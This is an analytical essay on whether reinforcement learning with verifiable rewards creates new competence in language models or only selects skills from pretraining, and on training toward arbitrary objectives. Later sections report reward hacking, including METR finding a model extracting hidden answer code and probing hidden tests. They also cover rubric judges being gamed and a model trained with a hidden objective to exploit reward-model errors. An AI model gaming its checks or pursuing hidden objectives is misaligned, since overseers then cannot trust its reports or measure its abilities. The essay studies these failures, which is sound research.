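Creation, one of Qu's three regimes, is the claim that reinforcement learning can succeed even when the primitive skills are missing. Each position could be right about some tasks but not others.

Whether training assembles existing parts or creates something new also depends on what counts as a part. Any computation can be divided into smaller ones, down to the network's additions and multiplications, and at that level training never creates anything new. Researchers can test the distinction only if they name the parts and check for them before training, as in the study of the rewriting grammar.

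### Two similar models that learned differently

Two models of the same size can respond differently to the same training, which suggests that the base model matters a great deal. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion weights, on the number puzzle Countdown for 250 steps of PPO with four attempts per problem. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

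Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate around step 30. The researchers used another language model to look for four habits in the answers: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and even more often than a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which still rarely backtracked.

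To find out whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that showed them. After the same reinforcement learning, this version of Llama did as well as Qwen. A version fine-tuned on meaningless filler of the same length stayed at roughly 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement. Examples that showed the habits but always ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones.

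The result with wrong answers is hard to explain if reinforcement learning only retrieves stored solutions. Those examples contained no successful Countdown solution for the model to copy, only ways of searching for one. Reinforcement learning then kept the habits that worked. When the examples showed all four habits, training increased backtracking and checking but reduced setting subgoals and working backward. The model seems to have become competent by combining general habits with ordinary arithmetic.

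Examples from Countdown might have taught Llama something specific to that game, so the researchers also tried more general training data. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama again caught up with Qwen. A control version of Llama, trained on pages without the habits that the same model had rewritten, improved only a little, so the rewriting alone didn't explain the gain.

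The experiment covers one game and two small models. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may depend on other habits. Llama reached roughly 30% while rarely showing any of the four habits, so some learning took place without them.

### Tracing answers back to the training text

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data Qwen was pretrained on. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on public datasets. These included mathematical documents and solved problems in recognizable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM were short programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 were programs in another style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 were ordinary sentences.

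The pretrained models mixed these formats. During reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, they settled on one, usually within a single pass through the problems. Accuracy rose most during this shift. In the 150-million-weight model pretrained on all three collections, single-attempt accuracy rose but pass@64 fell slightly toward the end, which is the pattern that sharpening produces.

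Reinforcement learning did not always converge on the model's most accurate or most common format. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, and switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started from a similar mixture but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate, and its overall accuracy fell. A model with 1 billion weights settled on ordinary sentences, although they had been its least common format and were less accurate than TinyGSM at the start.

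These results are strong evidence that pretraining determines the style of a trained model's answers, but weaker evidence about the ability behind them, because format is the easiest part to trace. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone still improved, even though it had no other style to switch to.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the larger models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems harder than the ones used in reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt.

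| Solved problems in pretraining | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| All three collections | 33.4 | 43.8 |

The researchers conclude that pretraining on problems resembling the test leads to larger gains. That holds for OpenMathInstruct2 but not for OpenMathInstruct1, which also contains such problems but was associated with a slightly smaller gain than TinyGSM alone. The weakest model improved most in relative terms, doubling its score.

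### Gains from random rewards

If training mainly selects something the model already has, even a poor reward might be enough. *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a Qwen2.5 model specialized for mathematics gained about 21 percentage points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Rewarding the model for matching a wrong answer also helped. Models from other families, such as Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

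At first sight this should be impossible. If the reward $r$ is independent of the attempt $y$, the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[r-b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. Random rewards therefore don't push the model in any direction on average. A systematic gain has to come from another part of the algorithm, most likely the cap on each update. The cap can affect likely and unlikely tokens differently, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

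Critics replied that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. A model that has memorized many answers can score higher when training makes it recall them more consistently, even if it reasons no better. The critics found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked.

If they are right, the original result is evidence of stored answers more than stored reasoning. It is still a good reason to be cautious about any claim based on Qwen models and old mathematics tests. The random-reward control is also easy to run on an invented task. When Xie and colleagues ran it on Snake, the model's scores barely changed.

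### How much a score can teach

Another argument for storage comes from counting information. A right-or-wrong reward has two possible values, so one attempt can convey at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin. It conveys less when the outcome is predictable. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, the average is at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Most the reward can convey, in bits per attempt |
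|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 12.5% | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5,324,800 attempts during training. Even if the verdict on each answer conveyed a full bit, the total would be only 0.67 megabytes, about the size of a novel in plain text. By comparison, the weights of a small model, stored as 7 billion 16-bit numbers, take up 14 gigabytes. In Manufactoria, the long plateau on HAS lasted about 346,000 attempts. If one in a thousand succeeded, the strict reward conveyed at most about 3,900 bits in that time, or 490 bytes, the length of a short paragraph. The warm-up with partial credit conveyed more, but the model could hardly have learned a whole method of programming from so little information.

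Experiments with very small updates also suggest that much of the competence comes from pretraining. John Morris and colleagues reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning while changing very few parameters. If an update of a hundred 16-bit numbers, or 200 bytes, is enough, nearly everything the improved model uses must be in the weights that stayed fixed. This result fits both storage, in which the update makes the model select a complete method more often, and assembly, in which it makes the model combine parts that it previously used separately. Trying equally small updates on the rewriting grammar, where researchers know which procedures the base model lacks, would help distinguish the two.

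The information argument holds for arbitrary facts. Suppose the objective is to guess a fixed random sequence of 20 symbols, each red or blue. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. With a right-or-wrong score, no method beats trying them one after another, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average to learn 20 bits. If the score is the number of symbols in the right place, a player can change one symbol at a time and finish in about 20 attempts.

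Winning at Go is different because the rules, which fit on a page, already determine which moves win. A player who knows them needs no further facts, only enough computation to work out the consequences. The reward can convey at most one bit per attempt about the outside world, but this doesn't limit how much the model can calculate from what it already has.

Besides its score, an attempt may include thousands of tokens of the model's own calculation, and the update changes the probability of all of them. If the attempt happens to use a method that also solves many other problems, a one-bit score can make the model more likely to solve them all. A score is therefore a poor way to teach facts, such as the biographies of invented people, but it may be enough for the model to find a strategy that follows from known rules.

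### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best evidence that optimization can create competence. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its designers supplied the rules of each game but no human games, and the network began with random weights. It became stronger than the best existing programs, which already played better than any person.

Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result. Training repeats four steps:

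1. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to look ahead through about 800 simulated continuations.
2. The program plays a move that the search favored, for both sides, until the game ends.
3. The optimizer changes the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

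The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the network has a slightly better player to imitate. Game results supply only a little outside information, and the rest comes from computation. Each game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, which is at most 1.58 bits, so 44 million games of chess yield less than 9 megabytes.

AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can produce abilities a model did not already have, though it trained under much more favorable conditions than a language model does.

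| | AlphaZero in chess | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | a model pretrained on human text |
| Amount of practice | 44 million games | 5.3 million attempts |
| Choices at each step | usually a few dozen legal moves | many thousands of tokens |
| Search during training | about 800 simulated continuations per move | none |
| Feedback | a target for every move, and the result | one score for the whole attempt |
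| Range of the result | one game | many subjects |

Self-play also gives a beginner some wins to learn from. Even when both sides play badly, some games end in checkmate, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. A model working on a puzzle it has never solved has no such opponent, and every attempt may score zero.

AlphaZero's training method worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each. This supports the claim that each goal can have its own competent model, at least when the rules are exact and simulation takes little compute, but it doesn't support the idea that one model can be ready for any goal.

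### Teaching chess to language models

An untrained network can learn chess from the rules and self-play, so chess is a direct test of whether language models can also learn it from a score. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from online chess puzzles. The prompt described the board in a compact notation and listed the legal moves. The model had to reason and then name the best move.

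The researchers compared two rewards. One gave 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The other was graded, based on a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. That network could solve 95.4% of such puzzles itself. The right-or-wrong reward failed completely with two of the models. The graded one usually did better, but every model leveled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, while the researchers estimated that human experts solve 60–80%.

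Hwang and colleagues blame the plateau on a lack of chess knowledge. They gave the untrained models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, and no model got any answer right. When asked which of two moves was better, the instruction-tuned versions were right 52–54% of the time, barely better than chance. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by OpenAI's o3, followed by reinforcement learning, did not raise the plateau, and it made one model worse. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning alone may not make up for missing knowledge of a subject.

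The study's test of board positions may overstate the problem, since one wrong character in the code made the whole answer wrong. The models also had very little practice compared with AlphaZero. The study is good evidence that a few small models lacked important parts of the competence, and that ordinary GRPO did not create them with this much training. It doesn't show what training on billions of moves would do.

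Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, examined whether the problem lay in how the models explored. If all eight attempts in a group choose the same move, the model learns nothing from GRPO, even with a graded reward. They therefore listed the allowed moves in the prompt. If no attempt found the best move, they removed the moves already tried from the list and sampled another group, up to four times, so the models had to consider moves they would otherwise have ignored.

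With the same engine-based reward, this method solved more new puzzles than GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained this way outperformed the 7-billion-weight version trained with ordinary GRPO. A variant trained on positions from games also played better moves in complete games, although its opponent was the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting. Poor exploration therefore explains part of what had looked like a lack of knowledge. However, the method needs a list of every legal move and a verifier that can already identify the best one, and few unprecedented objectives offer both.

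In the same experiment, first successes were not especially scarce. The untrained models named the right move in 5.7% and 8.9% of samples. At the lower rate, about 37% of groups of eight samples would contain at least one success if all positions were equally hard. But a random guess among 30 legal moves would be right 3% of the time, so many of these successes may have been luck. Reinforcing a lucky guess in one position does little to help a model find the right move in the next, as with the mathematics problems that models failed to learn despite producing some correct answers.

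Researchers got better results when they first supplied the missing knowledge. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) began with a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights that solved almost no puzzles. They used Stockfish to find the best line of play for about 39,000 training positions, and had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, explain each line as if it were discovering the solution. The small model learned from these explanations and then practiced on other puzzles with a right-or-wrong reward. The table shows the percentage of puzzles it solved at each stage.

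| Training | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | All 900 test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 51 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 40.9 |
| Explanations, then reinforcement learning | 65 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 48.1 |

Most of the competence came from the explanations. With 16,000 explanations instead of 39,000, the model solved 29.7% of the puzzles before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added 7 percentage points overall but slightly lowered the score on the hardest puzzles, where Tang and colleagues suspect the explanations were least reliable. The final model did better than its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8% by itself, because Stockfish had corrected the teacher's chess.

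These scores are not directly comparable with the plateau at 25–30%, because the test was different and the prompt also listed the location of every piece. But they show that the plateau was not a fixed limit for small models. Larger models score higher. GPT-5 solved 76.7% of the same puzzles, although its training data is secret and may have included a lot of chess.

The chess results so far support assembly, at least at the scale of these experiments. All three experiments used a score based on the engine's evaluations of the best moves, and that score helped much more once the model also had explanations to learn from. No engine or book could supply explanations for an objective that nobody has pursued. Self-play like AlphaZero's might replace them, but none of these experiments came close to the amount of practice AlphaZero had.

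### How early reinforcement learning can begin

If reinforcement learning depends on competence acquired in pretraining, it should fail on a model pretrained on very little text. To test this, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, saved copies of a 1-billion-weight model at different points in its pretraining on 50 billion tokens. They then trained each copy with GRPO on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and the expected format.

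After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 also rose. From 10 billion tokens onward, training the model directly with GRPO, without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining, gave about the same accuracy as first fine-tuning it on one worked solution per problem and then using GRPO.

Mathematics made up 20% of the pretraining text, so even the earliest copy had probably read around 800 million tokens of it. Some reinforcement learning runs that started from copies with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining failed to improve, and the reported results omit those runs. The base copies also had eight solved examples in their prompts, while the copies trained with reinforcement learning had none, so their scores come from different test conditions.

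The effect of reinforcement learning on pass@32 depended on whether the model had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Fine-tuning raised pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model has less left to discover because it has already seen the solutions.

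The paper calls the rise in pass@32 an expansion of what the model can do. But a base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts would usually fail all 32, so the gain could still be sharpening, where training makes solutions the model can already produce more likely. The experiment shows that a model can learn from the reward long before pretraining ends, but not whether the resulting solutions were new.

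Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining made the gains from GRPO much larger. Using a model four times as large raised the scores before and after GRPO, but not the difference between them. If reinforcement learning created competence by itself, more practice should eventually make up for a weaker start, but sampling more attempts at each problem did not change the final result.

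More pretraining can leave less for reinforcement learning to add. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on generated arithmetic stories and varied how many of the harder stories appeared in pretraining. Reinforcement learning added most when the model had seen a limited number of them. When stories needing 7 to 10 operations made up 20% of the data, it raised pass@128 on stories with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 percentage points. When pretraining already covered a large share of the harder stories, the final scores were higher but reinforcement learning added little. The assembly position predicts this, because a model needs enough parts to build the longer solution and has no need to build it if pretraining already supplied it.

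For an unprecedented objective, a model therefore needs some training before reinforcement learning begins. Nobody can collect examples of the finished strategy, but a designer can often generate text that shows the individual operations, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did for their rewriting grammar. Gandhi and colleagues needed only 8.3 million tokens to give Llama the habits it lacked. This is harder when the designer doesn't know which operations a successful strategy will need.

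## From a scored task to an arbitrary objective

Each experiment so far trained a model on one objective or a small family of related ones. The claim that RLVR can make a language model competent at any objective is much broader. An argument for it needs five premises:

1. A program can score the objective.
2. Some success, at least partial, is within the model's reach.
3. Training raises the score.
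4. A higher score means more competence at the objective.
5. Nothing in premises 1 to 4 depends on what the objective is.

If all five premises hold, developers can use RLVR to produce a competent model for any goal, though perhaps a different model for each. The last premise is open to doubt. The verifier gives the optimizer only a number for any objective, but objectives differ in how easily a program can score them, how close a model already is to success, and how well the score matches what the designer wanted.

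### Which objectives a program can score

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2013) argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards an agent for bringing about the states of the world the goal describes. RLVR needs a goal that can be measured in practice, not just in principle, because it has to score a very large number of attempts.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which states that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But he also points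 out that a benchmark has to be easy to check to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about other tasks.

How strange an objective is has little to do with how easily a program can score it.

| When a score is available | Ordinary objective | Strange objective |
|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | Writing a program that passes its tests | Reciting the decimals of pi |
| After years | Finding a diet that improves health | Making a forest grow in a spiral |
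| Never, because people disagree about success | Giving wise advice | Making a city more dreamlike |

An objective can be easy to score even when nobody knows the best solution. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on this problem by proposing solutions and testing them. A program can measure each proposed outer hexagon without being given the smallest possible size.

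Long delays are harder to overcome. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers had the model produce 8,192 attempts at a time and divided them among 16 training steps, so the run's 10,400 steps required 650 successive batches. If the scores for each batch took a week to arrive, the same run would last more than 12 years. If they took five years, as in a diet study, it would last 3,250 years. Testing more attempts at once wouldn't help, because the model has to be trained on each batch before it produces the next.

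A developer could train for fewer steps or replace the real world with a simulation. But a simulation requires someone to know how the world responds to the model's actions, and people are least likely to know this for an objective that nobody has pursued. The developer could also reward something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure instead of lifespan. That makes training possible, but a model could learn to lower blood pressure in ways that don't make anyone live longer.

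### When another model gives the score

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that developers can use a language model as the judge for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules. The judge's score is not a verifiable reward in the strict sense, but GRPO can use it the same way. Judges therefore extend training to objectives such as giving good medical advice. Keeping a judge reliable while a model trains against it is an open problem, according to the survey.

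*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score $J$ as the sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of attempt $y$ at problem $x$, $B$ is the judge's bias toward features such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Like a random reward, noise unrelated to the attempt doesn't push training in any direction on average, but bias does because it depends on the text. If a short answer has a true quality of 0.6 and a long one has a true quality of 0.5 but gets a bonus of 0.2 for length, the judge scores the long one higher, and training makes long answers more likely.

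Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's apparent improvement came from mistakes by the judge, the model that graded its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and the judge decided which of them were present. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B.

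Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items that the judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models, from three different companies, all rejected it. The table gives the share of new credits that were wrong.

| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

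In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the item asked for two things and the answer contained only one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training. A better judge therefore helps a great deal, but GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, and training can require millions of judgements.

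Even an accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Strong models rated the trained model's answers higher when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's answers higher when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer and less often factually correct. The strongest judges in this study are language models and may share some biases, although they agree with human graders about as often as human graders agree with one another.

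People are imperfect judges too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human choices among four texts. Even the researchers agreed with one another on which text to pick only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When they trained the model to summarize news articles, it copied 98% of its sentences whole from the article, yet raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. The researchers suspect that some raters looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

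### Whether all objectives are equally within reach

Being able to score an objective doesn't mean a model can learn it. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* offers a reason why models might be able to learn some objectives but not others. It distinguishes "orthogonality in design", where each goal can have its own system, from "orthogonality at runtime", where one system can switch between arbitrary goals.

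A system with orthogonality at runtime might have one part that predicts the consequences of actions, another that searches for plans, and a third that scores the results. A user could replace the third part without changing the others. The essay argues that this flexibility is inefficient, because the system has to keep information irrelevant to its current goal and work out a new plan each time. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this work by training actions that are good for one reward directly into the weights, but those actions may be bad for another reward.

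A reader commenting on the essay suggests that pretrained language models fall somewhere in between, since they can pursue any goal a person would plausibly have. The RLVR experiments fit this description fairly well. In Manufactoria, a small model mastered HAS, which requires a textbook method, but not PREPEND, which requires one suited to that machine. The model could partly succeed on PREPEND, but its score leveled off. Premise 3 therefore does not follow from premise 2.

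These results suggest that RLVR works better on objectives close to human practice, though nobody has measured this across a broad sample of objectives. Only the method has to be close, so a model trained on human skills could serve many purposes that no human has ever had, such as maximizing paperclips. The objectives most likely to stay out of reach are those that need an unfamiliar method and give no credit for partial progress.

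One reply is that the orthogonality thesis claims only that such agents are possible, not that they are equally easy to build. Armstrong explicitly limits his argument to showing that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any final goal, and doesn't try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

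According to Armstrong, someone who denies the thesis would have to believe that, for some goal G, no reinforcement learning of any kind could train a highly capable system to pursue G. They would also have to believe that a human society would fail to build such a system even if it tried for a million years with enormous resources. These are extremely strong claims, and a small model's failure on PREPEND after a few days of training is almost no evidence for them.

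The reply successfully defends the thesis, but it doesn't support premise 5, which is about what happens when developers use an actual training method. Armstrong himself expects human goals to be the easiest to give an AI system, because people understand them best. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers who show that almost any goal is possible for an intelligent system and then argue as if dangerous goals were likely. Someone who moves from "RLVR could work for any objective" to "RLVR will work about equally well for any objective" makes a similar mistake.

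Armstrong also describes a way to make competence independent of the goal. Suppose someone builds an "oracle", a system that accurately predicts the results of any action. A less capable agent with goal G could query the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that best serves G. Changing G would require no retraining. Xu and colleagues built something similar on a tiny scale for the game Baba Is You. A language model wrote the current rules as code, and an ordinary search program planned the moves. The approach is harder to use when nobody can write down the rules or there are too many options to search.

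### High scores without the intended result

A model may also earn a high score without doing what the designer wanted, which is known as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give it a formal definition. They compare the reward used in training, called the proxy, with the true reward, which measures what the designer cares about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

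$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress to the training algorithm but makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, a robot with a higher score never cleans fewer rooms, because the unscored kitchen can at most offset a one-point lead.

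That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of all days. Its average proxy reward is 0.5 and its average true reward is 1.5. Another robot cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and averages 0.6 on both. The second robot scores higher on the proxy even though it does much less cleaning. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another.

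A language model samples its tokens, so the result is relevant to RLVR. But it shows only that a harmful change exists among all possible policies, not that training will find it. In the rewriting grammar, GRPO kept rule-breaking rare even though the verifier didn't check the intermediate steps.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the scoring rule is wrong, as in a boat-racing game where a program learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. In the other, the rule is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a bug that lets an agent skip the task. Developers have to change the scoring rule in the first case and repair the environment in the second.

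Frontier models exploit such holes often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

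| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. METR considers none of them a robust measure of Sol's ability, and it judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models. It also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. These attempts were part of a test, but training with the same flaws in the verifier would have rewarded the exploits and made them more common.

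Premise 4 is true when the objective is the score itself, because the model that earns the highest score is by definition the most competent at earning it. For example, if the objective is to make one program output the largest possible number, no way of achieving that is a hack. But people usually want something that the score only stands for, such as working software or actual paperclips, and then premise 4 has to be checked separately for each verifier.

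Checking is harder for an unprecedented objective, because people have little experience of what honest success looks like. In SynergyCorp, the office game, stealing a colleague's lunch is a legitimate way to get promoted, but someone who knows only real offices might mistake it for an exploit. Even in familiar subjects, training can make a model's work harder to judge. OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility* reports that when a strong model was optimized only for correct answers, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when assessing its solutions. A verifier that checks every step against exact rules avoids much of this difficulty, but it must be given those rules.

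### Being good at an objective and having it as a goal

Even if all the premises hold for some objective and a model becomes very good at it, the model may not have that objective as a goal. A chess program can play well when someone starts a game but do nothing to bring about more games. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so competence at a scored task is only part of what it describes.

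In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The reward doesn't by itself create a computation about the button, and a robot whose goal is to put trash away has no reason to press it.

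Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that reliably comes with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favors seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such.

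Other writers dispute how far this goes. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. That description fits an agent that plans by calculating the expected reward of each option well. Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, that don't plan this way. But a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and reward-seeking machines before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning might strengthen existing thoughts about reward. This is a harder problem for Turner, who acknowledges in his essay that he hadn't yet analyzed how pretraining changes the argument.

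Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state from a success metric. RLVR always has a success metric, because the verifier computes one. Whether the trained model also steers toward a target state, and which one, depends on how it behaves in situations that training did not cover. A model that exploits a flaw in a test might have a high score as its goal, or it might only have learned methods that passed earlier tests.

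Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. First they trained it on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model went on to exploit others described in the documents, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

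Separate habits would not explain this result, since the model acted on an error it had only read about. It seems to have connected the behaviors through a common aim. But the documents described that connection in ordinary language, and adding chocolate to a recipe takes no new skill. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can give a model a strange objective that carries over to new cases, but it does little to show whether training can also make the model competent at pursuing it. In Manufactoria, the model acquired a skill, but nobody tested whether it had also acquired a goal.

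### A reward with its sign reversed

An accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows how little the training procedure depends on which direction counts as good. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a style that human raters liked. A reward model learned to predict the raters' choices, and PPO trained the language model to maximize

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

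Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\rho$ is the original model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from $\rho$. The raters judged only style, so it was the penalty that kept the text fluent.

While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of $R$ would also have turned the penalty into a bonus for drifting away from natural language, and the model would have ended up writing gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The description is brief, but the natural reading is that the two reversals canceled out for the penalty, so the model was maximizing

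$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The best possible model under each objective has a simple form:

$$\text{intended: }\;\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\qquad\text{reversed: }\;\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The researchers scaled $r$ so that the original model's texts had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and a text scores −2. The intended objective divides the ratio of its probability to that of a text with an average score by $e^4$, or about 55. The reversed objective multiplies that ratio by about 55 instead, with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

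The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon produced only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a training run, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt a production line.

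The same base model and algorithm thus worked for two opposite objectives, and nobody had to design a new method for the second. This supports premise 5's claim that the optimizer pursues whatever the score rewards. It also shows that the model's fluency did not depend on the purpose its developers had in mind.

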